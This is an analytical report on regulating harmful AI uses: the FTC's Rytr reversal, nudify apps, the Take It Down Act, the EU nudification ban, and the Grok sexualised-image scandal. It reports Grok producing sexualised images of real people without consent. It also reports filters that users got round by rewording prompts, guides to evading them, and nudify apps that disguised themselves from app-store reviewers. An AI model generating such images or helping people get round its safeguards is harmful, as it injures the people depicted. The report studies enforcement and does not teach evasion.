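Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the FTC appears to have cancelled a final order on its own initiative only once or twice before in two decades. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytrs Block* argues that businesses will probably face more uncertainty because settled cases are now a less reliable guide. A future Commission could reverse course again. No court has ruled on whether Rytr broke the law, and Holyoak warned at the outset against using settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject.

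### Was the review tool like a pencil?

Ferguson argued mainly that nearly everything has unlawful uses. If the FTC could condemn Rytr because someone might use it to write a fake review, he wrote, it could also condemn the makers of pencils, word processors and billboards. Toolmakers usually can't see what happens to a text after the user copies it, so a company liable for every use would have reason to withdraw features that most people use honestly. He also saw a threat to free speech, because the government would be restricting a product that helps people express themselves.

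On this view, the law should pursue the people who post fake reviews, which an FTC rule prohibits. According to Reed Smith, the FTC announced warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of that rule roughly half an hour after it announced the Rytr reversal.

The commissioners who brought the case denied that they were condemning a general-purpose tool. The FTC replied to eight commenters, four who had supported the case and four, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who had opposed it. In its letters to the critics, the FTC (2024) wrote that a company would not break the law by "simply offering review generation services". The case rested on both the feature's design and records of its use. The feature needed almost no input, had no limit on volume and produced detailed accounts of experiences nobody had had, and the records showed subscribers generating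 thousands of them.

The pencil comparison is weak on one point, because the software invents details, such as a dog's shinier coat, and a pencil does not. When a person types two short phrases and posts the result, the software has supplied nearly all of the deception. Holyoak replied that users chose the tone and decided whether to edit or post the draft, which is true, but the tool is still less passive than a pencil.

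Even so, the dissenters were probably right about this complaint. The FTC's facts pointed to a narrower case, in which Rytr had reason to know that a few dozen subscribers were mass-producing fake reviews and kept serving them. That case would have fitted the third situation in the table. It would also have justified a narrower remedy, such as limits on volume and a duty to investigate the heaviest users, instead of a ban on the whole feature.

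A knowledge standard can discourage a company from monitoring its customers, because what it learns can make it liable. A "reason to know" standard reduces that incentive, but how much depends on what courts expect a company to notice.

### Companies that deceived their own customers

The FTC has found it much easier to pursue companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. DoNotPay, another target of Operation AI Comply, advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had neither tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check its work. The final order, which the FTC (2025) approved 5–0, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence. Ferguson supported this case on the same day he dissented from the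 one against Rytr.

The FTC's new leadership has continued in this direction. In August 2025 the agency sued Air AI, which sold AI-related business opportunities to entrepreneurs and small businesses, over false claims about earnings and refunds. The proposed settlement of March 2026 includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the defendants could not pay. Air AI's operators must pay $50,000 and may no longer sell business opportunities.

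These cases are simpler to prove because the FTC can compare a company's advertising with its product, and does not have to establish what a third party did or what the company knew about it. But these cases protect the people who buy AI services, so they would not help someone who chose a bad roofer because of a fabricated review.

In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta (August 2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC does less about what AI products can do and continues to punish false claims about them. None of the recent cases DiResta surveys holds an AI company responsible for its customers' misuse.

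### The supplier theory since Rytr

The FTC has used the means and instrumentalities theory again, this time against two small marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. They supplied "Active Listening", a supposed AI service that they claimed could target advertisements using conversations overheard by people's smart devices. Cox Media Group (not the internet provider in the copyright case) resold it to small businesses.

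According to the FTC's *Complaint* against MindSift, the service consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup, and it did not listen to anyone. MindSift had given Cox Media Group sales language, including the question "Where do you want us to listen?", and had ghost-written answers to sceptical customers. The FTC charged both suppliers with deceiving customers directly and with giving Cox Media Group the means to do so.

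Cox Media Group agreed to pay $880,000, and the two suppliers $25,000 each, to compensate Cox Media Group's customers. The FTC (2026) made the orders final in August. The case clearly fits the first situation in the table because the suppliers wrote the false statements themselves. It shows that the theory survived the Rytr reversal, but it offers little guidance on whether a toolmaker is liable when a customer misuses a working AI tool.

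The agency has not ruled out action against intermediaries. In September 2026, it asked for comments on whether to update its impersonation rule or take other action against advertising systems that may help scams spread, according to Newsroom America. It also enforces the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent.

The FTC has also taken more interest in the largest model developers. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). Subpoenas followed in October (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC could build a case on what the companies told the public about safety without reviving the theory it used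 against Rytr. The FTC's reversal does not bind state attorneys general, and some have sued under consumer-protection laws over sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI.

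## Have lawsuits and takedowns removed nudify apps?

Lawsuits and takedowns have closed some nudify apps, but most of the biggest are still running. These apps use AI to turn a photograph of a real, clothed person into a naked or sexual image. By February 2026, a lawsuit by San Francisco's city attorney had led 11 sites to close, at least in California. On 2 December 2026, as an EU-wide ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still open in Germany and Italy.

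The FTC dropped its order against Rytr partly because a review-writing tool can also produce honest reviews. The operator of a site that advertises undressing people in uploaded photos can hardly make the same argument, so intent is fairly easy to show. Identifying the operator and making them stop or pay is harder.

### How the business works

App stores are often the main way people reach nudify apps, and search engines are another, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The customer uploads an ordinary portrait, and an AI model redraws the person without clothes. Signing up takes only an email address and the first few images are free, according to Köver (2026) in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. The site charges for more images. Many sites also sell explicit videos and let customers choose sex acts and poses from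 a menu.

San Francisco's complaint describes sites whose operators adapt open-source models instead of developing their own, KQED reports. The models' developers may add safeguards to later releases, but the earlier releases stay in circulation, along with versions that others have trained to produce pornography. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found at least two large sites sending photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a site runs its own copy, Alibaba can't switch that copy off.

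Operators are more vulnerable to being cut off by the companies that keep their sites running. Mantzarlis found that they still relied on Google and on Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, and found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites. Indicator, which published this investigation, had examined 85 nudify sites in July 2025 and found that 62 used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare and 54 let customers sign in with a Google account.

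Indicator also estimated that 18 of those sites had together taken between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in six months. It based this on subscription prices, the traffic the sites sent to payment companies, and a guess at how many visitors become customers. The top of the range is seven times the bottom, so the estimate shows little more than that the business makes millions of dollars.

### Pursuing the operators

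San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. He relied on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography, and on California's unfair competition law. His office blacked out the sites' names in the public copy of the complaint and had not yet identified many of the owners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024).

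It makes sense for a public authority to bring such a case, because a city attorney can sue over the service itself. A private plaintiff would first need to know which site made the image. Chiu said that this is almost impossible to work out, which is partly why victims had found virtually no legal recourse.

The first settlement was with a company called Briver, which accepted a $100,000 penalty and a permanent injunction, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* reports that ten sites were by then "offline or no longer accessible in California". That count could include sites that block Californians but still serve users elsewhere.

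Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the city had served eight defendants by February 2026. Briver and Richard Tang had settled, and Chiu expected default judgments against at least three companies, Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs. His office was still trying to serve another defendant, Gaofan Xu. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, again "at least in California".

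That is a good result for a city acting alone, but a default judgment is worth little if the defendant has no assets within the court's reach. Legal experts told the Daily Journal that the litigation might lead to wider challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, but a defendant who never appears in court won't raise one.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had already fined Itai Tech £50,000 in November 2025 because its nudify site lacked the age checks that the Online Safety Act requires for pornography. Ofcom fined it another £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information. The maximum would have been at least £18 million. The main fine concerned only who could see the site's pornography, so an operator could add the required age checks and still sell adults fake nude pictures of their colleagues.

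### When suppliers act

In June 2025 Meta sued one of its advertisers, Joy Timeline HK, in Hong Kong. Joy Timeline is the company behind a group of nudify apps called CrushAI, and Meta said it had repeatedly got around Meta's advertising checks after its ads were removed. The suit aimed to stop Joy Timeline from advertising CrushAI on Meta's platforms, so even a complete win would have left the apps online. A win could still have hurt them, because a nudify app needs a steady supply of new customers. But the ads Mantzarlis found in December 2026 suggest that Meta still hadn't stopped the wider industry from advertising on its platforms.

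Operators have disguised nudify apps to get past app stores, which review every app before listing it and so in principle have more control than advertising systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) describes a WIRED investigation into a network of more than 400 apps and domains that posed as pet-photo and workout tools. They loaded sexual deepfake generators only under certain conditions, so a reviewer might see only the pet photos. Apple removed 19 apps, and Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025. In a separate test, researchers using accounts registered to 13-year-olds downloaded 135 nudify apps from Apple's and Google's stores.

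MrDeepfakes is the clearest example of a service closing because a supplier withdrew. It was the best-known site for sharing and commissioning deepfake pornography, rather than a nudify app. When it closed in May 2025, a notice on the site said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn and that data loss had made it impossible to continue. The notice didn't name the provider or explain why it had left, so it's unclear whether legal pressure played any part.

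A nudify site would probably recover more easily from what happened to MrDeepfakes, which had years of videos and a community of users to lose. A nudify site consists of a copy of a model that anyone can download, a payment page and a domain name, and its operator can replace all three.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing this patchwork with a legal duty on suppliers. App stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars would have to carry out due diligence and would be liable for failing to prevent the abuse. This would help most where the operator is anonymous but its suppliers can be identified. It would be less effective against operators who lie to each supplier, as those behind the pet-photo apps did.

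### The Take It Down Act

The main US statute on these images, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, is aimed at publication. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a realistic AI fake, or to threaten to do so. Publishing carries up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a child. Making such a picture and keeping it private is not an offence under the Act, and neither is selling the tool. (Other laws, such as those on child sexual abuse material, may still apply.)

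Since 19 May 2026, the second part of the Act has required platforms to offer a way to request removal, and to take down an image and "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). A cropped or altered copy may need a separate request because it is not identical.

In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 nudify sites, which it did not name publicly. It alleged that the sites had given people no process for requesting removal (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). It threatened civil penalties of up to $53,088 per offence (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*). The FTC's chairman had also written to large platforms, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

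The legal basis for the 12 letters is debatable. The removal duty binds only a "covered platform", which mostly means a site whose main purpose is to let users share content. A nudify site that sends each picture privately to one customer doesn't seem to fit that description. But the definition also covers sites that regularly publish, host or make available intimate images without consent, and "make available" could include sending a picture to a customer. In its letter, the FTC said only that it had "reason to believe" that each recipient was covered.

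Even if the FTC is right, a nudify site could comply by adding a removal form and keep making fake nudes of people. Few victims could use the form, because they seldom know which site made the picture. The removal duty should be more useful on the social networks and messaging services where the pictures spread.

### What the EU has banned

The EU has gone further and banned the tools themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Members of the European Parliament had pushed for the change, and the large number of sexualised images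 that Grok produced in early 2026 brought it far more public attention.

A company may not put such a system on the EU market in either of two cases:

- **Generating the material is the system's intended purpose.** This is aimed at the nudify apps themselves.
- **The system wasn't made for this, but produces the material anyway.** The output must be "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification, and the system must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This is how the ban reaches general-purpose image generators and chatbots.

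A general photo editor might refuse a blunt request to undress a woman but comply nearly every time the user rewords it. Rewording isn't a technical modification, so the company behind the editor could be in breach unless its safeguards were otherwise adequate. If the editor produces nudes only after someone has retrained its model on pornography, responsibility shifts to that person. Köver explains that an open model stripped of its safeguards counts as a new system, for which the person who modified it is liable.

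| System | Does the ban cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A site that sells undressing and asks users to tick a consent box | Almost certainly | Undressing is its purpose, and a tick does not show that the person in the photo agreed |
| A general image generator that undresses real people on request and has weak filters | Yes | The result is foreseeable and reproducible |
| An open model that a third party has retrained for pornography | Yes, but the third party is liable | The third party made a significant technical modification |
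| A tool that puts a real person in a bikini | Probably not | The picture shows no intimate parts |
| A try-on app for lingerie that shows intimate parts | No, if the person shown has explicitly consented | The ban depends on the lack of consent |

The ban also covers using a system to make such material, but the AI Act's rules on use do not apply to people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. National criminal law therefore governs cases such as a teenager making a fake nude from a classmate's photo.

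Under the AI Act, authorities can fine a large company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, which presumably include most nudify operators, the limit is the lower of the two. At the top of Indicator's estimate, the average site would have taken in about $2 million a year, which would limit its fine to roughly $143,000. The €35 million figure is therefore almost meaningless for the sites the ban is named after, though it is a real threat to a company like Google.

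### What counts as a reasonable safeguard?

The regulation's wording leaves room for disagreement about how effective safeguards must be. The operative article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. The explanatory text at the start treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If a company's filter stops 99 attempts in 100, the company could say that it has sufficiently reduced the likelihood, while a victim of the attempt that got through could argue that the filter isn't reliable.

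OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of real people, but Köver notes that users can get around the blocks. The regulation expects companies to correct misuse that they observe or that others report, but it doesn't demand perfection. A company would seem to be in a good position if it fixes each workaround promptly, but not if it ignores reports.

Open models are harder to control because developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, though they can still decide what to train on and what to release. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch warned that making these developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others would stifle independent research and leave the market to a few large corporations. The regulation partly accommodates this concern by making a model's release strategy a factor in which corrective measures count as reasonable.

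The Commission published draft guidelines on these rules on the day the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to comply with the ban before the guidelines are final.

In the United States, Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, calls nudify apps bad and thinks people should shun them, but considers the Minnesota law "ridiculously overbroad". The EU's drafters tried to avoid a similar objection to their ban by limiting it to realistic pictures of identifiable people and exempting systems with adequate safeguards.

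### Nine sites out of ten

Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz checked the ten most-visited nudify sites on 2 December and could open nine from both Germany and Italy. They also uploaded a photorealistic picture of a woman to all ten, and none rejected it because of its content. Eight started to undress the woman without payment, and six showed a fully nude result for free. The researchers found that the sites' main precaution was asking users to confirm, through checkboxes and pop-up warnings, that they had consent. Bot Mutiny reports that Shultz told WIRED the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition".

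The researchers had used AI to generate the woman in the picture so that they wouldn't undress a real person without consent. That was the right choice, but it weakens the test as legal evidence, because the ban protects identifiable people and a nude picture of an invented woman doesn't breach it. An operator could claim that its system would have refused a photo of a real person. That claim is hard to believe when a site's only visible check is a tick box, but a regulator would have to disprove it. Mantzarlis suggests either giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos or letting testers legally use real photos that people have donated for testing.

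The check shows that most operators hadn't left voluntarily, but it was done on the ban's first morning, too early to show how well regulators will enforce it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports the same count from a study that Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. This is probably the same research and not independent confirmation, since Shultz has also written for that think tank and the traffic figures match.

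Only one of the ten sites appeared to have gone offline, and it was governed by Estonian law. Bot Mutiny reports that two of the ten are registered in the EU or connected to it, and the other eight operate from outside. One site is a very small sample, but it fits the pattern in San Francisco, where legal pressure worked best on operators who could be reached.

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, as saying that the law was "stopping it at source". Whether it does so depends mainly on national authorities, and Belgium, Austria and Croatia had reportedly not yet appointed theirs. Germany's regulator has received more than 40 new staff positions for its duties under the AI Act.

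In the meantime, the Commission can put pressure on the suppliers. On the first day of the ban, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services. These are only requests for information, but they went to companies with European offices and a lot to lose.

### Traffic and traces after a takedown

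Nobody appears to have tracked the same group of sites from before a takedown until well after it, so the effect on traffic has to be inferred from separate counts. The 16 sites that San Francisco sued had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. In October 2026 the ten most-visited nudify sites had more than 38 million visits, including 6.3 million from the EU, based on estimates from the analytics company Similarweb.

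Ten sites recently drew more visits in a month than the 16 sites San Francisco sued used to average. This is fairly strong evidence that the market has survived, but poor evidence that it has grown, because the two lists contain different sites. Indicator's July 2025 study suggests a decline, with an average of 18.5 million visitors a month across 85 sites, though it may have counted people instead of visits. None of these figures can show whether a closed site reopened under a new name or lost its customers to a rival.

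Google can still list a site's pages after the site is removed. Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known to host deepfake pornography or similar material. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with such material, 46 of them women. Manipulated sexual images of only eight were live at the time. For 26, Google still listed pages on domains that had since gone offline, for example because authorities had seized them.

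A person who searches for one of those politicians can still see her name next to the title of a pornographic page, even if the link is dead. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudify tool. These pages may contain no unlawful images, so a removal request aimed at images could miss them. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines automatically drop every result from a seized domain, and that the EU extend its ban to gateway sites.

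## What followed when Grok made sexualised images of real people?

In March 2026 a Dutch court ordered the companies behind Grok to stop it from generating images that undress people without their consent, or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year. Governments in Asia, Europe and the United States reacted within weeks, but Ofcom and the European Commission had not decided their cases by early December.

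Unlike many nudify operators, xAI is easy to find and trained its own model. It also ran the chatbot, and its sister company X published many of the results, so the developer, the deployer and the platform belonged to one group. (That group has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and xAI now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.) Responsibility is still hard to assign, because some of the laws apply to X and not to xAI, and the company blames its users.

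### An edit button on every picture

Around 29 December 2025, X announced that its users could edit pictures on the platform with Grok. The judgment of Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026), the Amsterdam District Court, describes several ways to do this:

- **The @grok account.** A user could address this account on X and ask it for an image.
- **The edit button.** Every image on X carried an option to edit it with Grok, which took the user to Grok's own app or website.
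- **The standalone app and website.** These also worked without X, but a "Share on X" button let the user post the result there directly.

The companies later restricted these routes at different times, which is one reason why testers kept finding gaps.

Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* (2026), a law firm's review of the British investigations, describes a trend of asking Grok to "put her in a bikini". In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) writes that users had Grok undress children in images, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes show them being physically harmed. X had the photos, the tool and the audience in one place, whereas a customer of a nudify site has to find the site, upload a photo and pass the result on.

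### How many images?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published the best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted on X on 22 January 2026. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted there between 29 December and 8 January. Software picked out the sexualised images, and people then checked those that seemed to show children. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, and 101 of these appeared to show a child. From this, CCDH estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images in that period, including 23,338 that appeared to show children, or one every 41 seconds.

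The figure for children rests on 101 pictures, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The CCDH also counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and it judged age by appearance. It didn't look at the prompts, so it can't tell how many images began as a photo of a real person who hadn't agreed. But it counted only images posted on X, so it missed any that people made in the app and kept.

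Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, because the CCDH's figure is a central estimate of how many images appeared to show children over 11 days, and nobody has checked each one against a legal definition. Even the low end of the CCDH's range is still a very large number for that period.

### Four changes in January

xAI and X changed Grok at least four times in January 2026, and people who tried it afterwards kept getting sexualised images.

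The first change came around 4 January, when xAI says it strengthened the filters that reject requests for sexualised images of children. Three days later, Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still making sexualised images of minors and well-known women.

On 9 January the @grok account stopped making images for people without a paid subscription. The companies told the Dutch court that this ended anonymous use. Virginia's attorney general argues in the state's lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable", according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Both descriptions can be true. Subscribers are easier to trace, but that only deters them if they expect someone to pursue them.

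X announced on 14 January that the @grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes such as bikinis. Within two days, The Guardian had used Grok to turn photos of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. The newspaper was also able to post the videos on X without any sign of moderation.

The companies say that on 20 January xAI applied similar limits worldwide to the Grok website and to Grok's other features on X. Reuters reporters tested Grok before and after this change, using photos of themselves and colleagues. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The samples are small and the prompts were not identical, so the new limits may not explain the drop. Grok produced such images even when the reporters said that the people shown had not consented, a finding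 that The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) was still citing in October.

WIRED investigated again in June and found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Those images may predate the January changes, so they are better evidence of poor removal than of weak filters. But guides to getting round the filters were also circulating openly.

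All these testers were trying to make Grok fail, so their results don't measure how often ordinary users got it to make sexualised images. The January limits probably reduced the number of these images on X, since they blocked the most public way of making them. But the tests show that the filters were unreliable for months after the companies said they had dealt with the problem.

### Who acted, and how fast

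| Who acted | First formal step | Law used | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocks on Grok, 10 and 11 January 2026 | National rules on online content | Both had restored access by early February |
| Ofcom | Investigation of X, 12 January | Online Safety Act | Open, with no findings; narrowed on 14 October |
| California's attorney general | Investigation, 14 January | State laws on deepfake pornography, child abuse images and unfair competition | Cease-and-desist letter sent on 16 January |
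| European Commission | Investigation of X, 26 January | Digital Services Act | Open on 3 December |
| British and Irish data-protection authorities | Investigations, 3 and 17 February | Data-protection law | Under investigation |
| Paris prosecutor | Search of X's offices, 3 February | French criminal law | Investigating judges took over in May |
| Offlimits, a Dutch charity | Writ, 24 February | Data-protection law and Dutch tort law | Injunction on 26 March |

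Indonesia and Malaysia could block Grok within days because they didn't first have to prove that anyone had broken the law. But the blocks cut off everyone in each country, including people using Grok lawfully, and couldn't stop someone abroad from using it to digitally undress a Malaysian woman. Both countries lifted their blocks after X promised better safeguards.

California's letter demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing the images. A cease-and-desist letter carries no penalty by itself, and the attorney general would have to sue to enforce it. It still helps a prosecutor because a company that has received one can't later say it didn't know.

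### The part of Grok that Ofcom could not investigate

Ofcom acted quickly at first, contacting X on Monday 5 January, giving it until Friday to explain itself and opening a formal investigation the following Monday (Ofcom, 2026). The investigation would examine whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to its service, had taken appropriate steps to stop people in Britain from seeing intimate images shared without consent, and had removed illegal material quickly.

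These duties all apply to platforms. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that makes a picture for one person, without searching the web, mostly falls outside it. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that it could therefore investigate X for spreading the images, but not xAI for creating illegal ones in the standalone app. It could only consider whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography. The same limit appeared in the Itai Tech case, where Ofcom fined a nudify site over its age checks rather than the nude images.

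The criminal law had a similar gap in January. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already an offence in Britain, but making or requesting one became an offence only on 6 February. Ten days later, the prime minister announced an amendment to bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. Macfarlanes contrasts the speed of this response with the more than four years the original Act took.

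Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Ofcom planned an audit for February and March, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices Ofcom controlled to see how X and Grok behaved. Ofcom's official case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), states that the regulator is still gathering evidence. Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice, which must come before any fine, and promises only another update "later this year". The News International reported that by October the case had reached the phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties, which makes it sound closer to a decision than it was.

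The investigation has led to one definite change. Ofcom found that users whose age had not been verified could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed this immediately. Ofcom said the fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. After the fix, Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from legal but harmful material, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content.

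In July 2026 the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI, Grok's developer, build permanent safeguards into the chatbot (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Grok had made sexualised images of her. Her case doesn't depend on whether a chatbot counts as a platform, but it asks a court to tell a company how to design a product, which is a lot to ask on behalf of one claimant.

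### Risk reports that left out Grok

The European Commission is examining whether X, a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its service in the EU. When it opened the case on 26 January, the Commission said that those risks seemed to have materialised already.

X has published three annual risk reports under the Act, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item" because X said its controls were adequate.

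Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X should have included Grok in its reports. Grok comes in three variants, and in Vergnolle's view each is either part of X's own service or a system related to it. The Act's duty to assess risks covers both. Vergnolle therefore rejects the defence X could try to make, that the Act regulates X, that Grok is a separate product from a separate company, and that a platform needn't report on another company's chatbot.

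This argument is very strong for the @grok account, which operates and posts on X. It is harder to make for the standalone app, which people can use without opening X. But X had put an edit button linking to the app on every image, and the app had a button linking back to X. It would be odd if a platform could build both links and still disclaim responsibility for the app.

Even a thorough annual report might have missed the worst risk, because the editing feature was new at the end of December 2025. The Act also requires a platform to assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks. A tool that lets anyone alter anyone else's photo seems a clear example. Whether X did this assessment may matter more to the outcome than what it left out of its annual reports.

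Vergnolle hopes the Commission will state plainly which systems a platform must include, so that companies can't choose what to leave out. As of 3 December 2026, the case was still pending. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover under the Act. It had earlier fined X €120 million for other breaches.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed its new ban on nudification tools or should have enforced the law it had. The Grok case partly supports enforcing existing law, since the Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risk. But that duty falls on large platforms, so the Act would have been much less help if xAI had released the same tool only as an app separate from X.

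### Why the Dutch court got there first

Data-protection law applies to anyone who decides how to use personal data, whether or not they run a platform. A photo of a recognisable woman is personal data, and so is an altered version of it. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office is therefore investigating both X and xAI over how they developed and offered Grok. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

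The Dutch charity Offlimits, which works against online sexual abuse, used the same body of law in a civil court. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026) reports that Offlimits sued because regulators were moving too slowly, and describes the result as the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over such material.

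Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February 2026 and at first got no reply. It served its writ on 24 February, and the court heard the case on 12 March and ruled two weeks later. Dutch law let the charity sue in the public interest without naming any victims, partly because it wasn't asking for damages. Offlimits relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for images of real people. For child abuse images it relied on the general Dutch law of tort, because a sexual image of an invented child may use nobody's personal data.

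Both sides told the court they wanted to prevent these images, but they disagreed about whether the companies had done enough. Lawyers for xAI and X wrote on 6 March that their clients "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok allowed intimate images of real people without consent. When the two sides met three days later, Offlimits said its own tests showed otherwise. The lawyers asked for the accounts, prompts and dates so that their clients could investigate. Later that day, Offlimits used Grok to make a new video that put a real person in a sexualised setting. It sent the companies examples of Grok's output on the eve of the hearing.

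The companies had some reason to complain about the short notice, but the judge was more interested in whether the safeguards worked. The companies had told the court that Grok could no longer produce child abuse images, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance, and the judge pointed out that these statements were inconsistent. It was also unclear why the January measures covered the website and Grok's features on X but apparently not the standalone app. Grok had also made the test video without checking whether the person in it had consented.

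The Dutch court's order bans xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people without their explicit permission, and from producing child abuse images in the Netherlands. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok is in breach. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) reports that the daily penalty applies separately to xAI, X Corp and X's Irish subsidiary, up to €10 million each. Each company would reach that limit after 100 days, and together they could owe €30 million.

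The ban's reach is less clear. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, describes it as protecting people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban works worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the people in its pictures live. This seems right in practice, since blocking the feature only for Dutch users wouldn't stop a user in Brazil from uploading a photo of someone from Utrecht. But the court gave a woman in Brazil no rights under the order, so she couldn't use it to claim a penalty.

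The Dutch order is also strict because it forbids the result, whereas the EU's nudification ban requires only reasonable safeguards. If the companies are right that no filter is perfect, they can be sure of complying only by stopping Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way at all.

The court was faster than Ofcom largely because it had less to decide. In Dutch summary proceedings, a judge can act on facts that seem sufficiently plausible, and a few failed tests were enough. Ofcom has to show that a platform's whole system fell short, let the company respond to its provisional findings, and then defend any fine on appeal. A summary judgment is also provisional, so a full trial could end differently.

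### The criminal investigation in Paris

French prosecutors were already investigating X before the Grok images appeared, over suspected abuse of its algorithms and fraudulent data. They then widened the case to cover suspected complicity in distributing child pornography and Grok's creation of sexual deepfakes. Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, and prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not attend.

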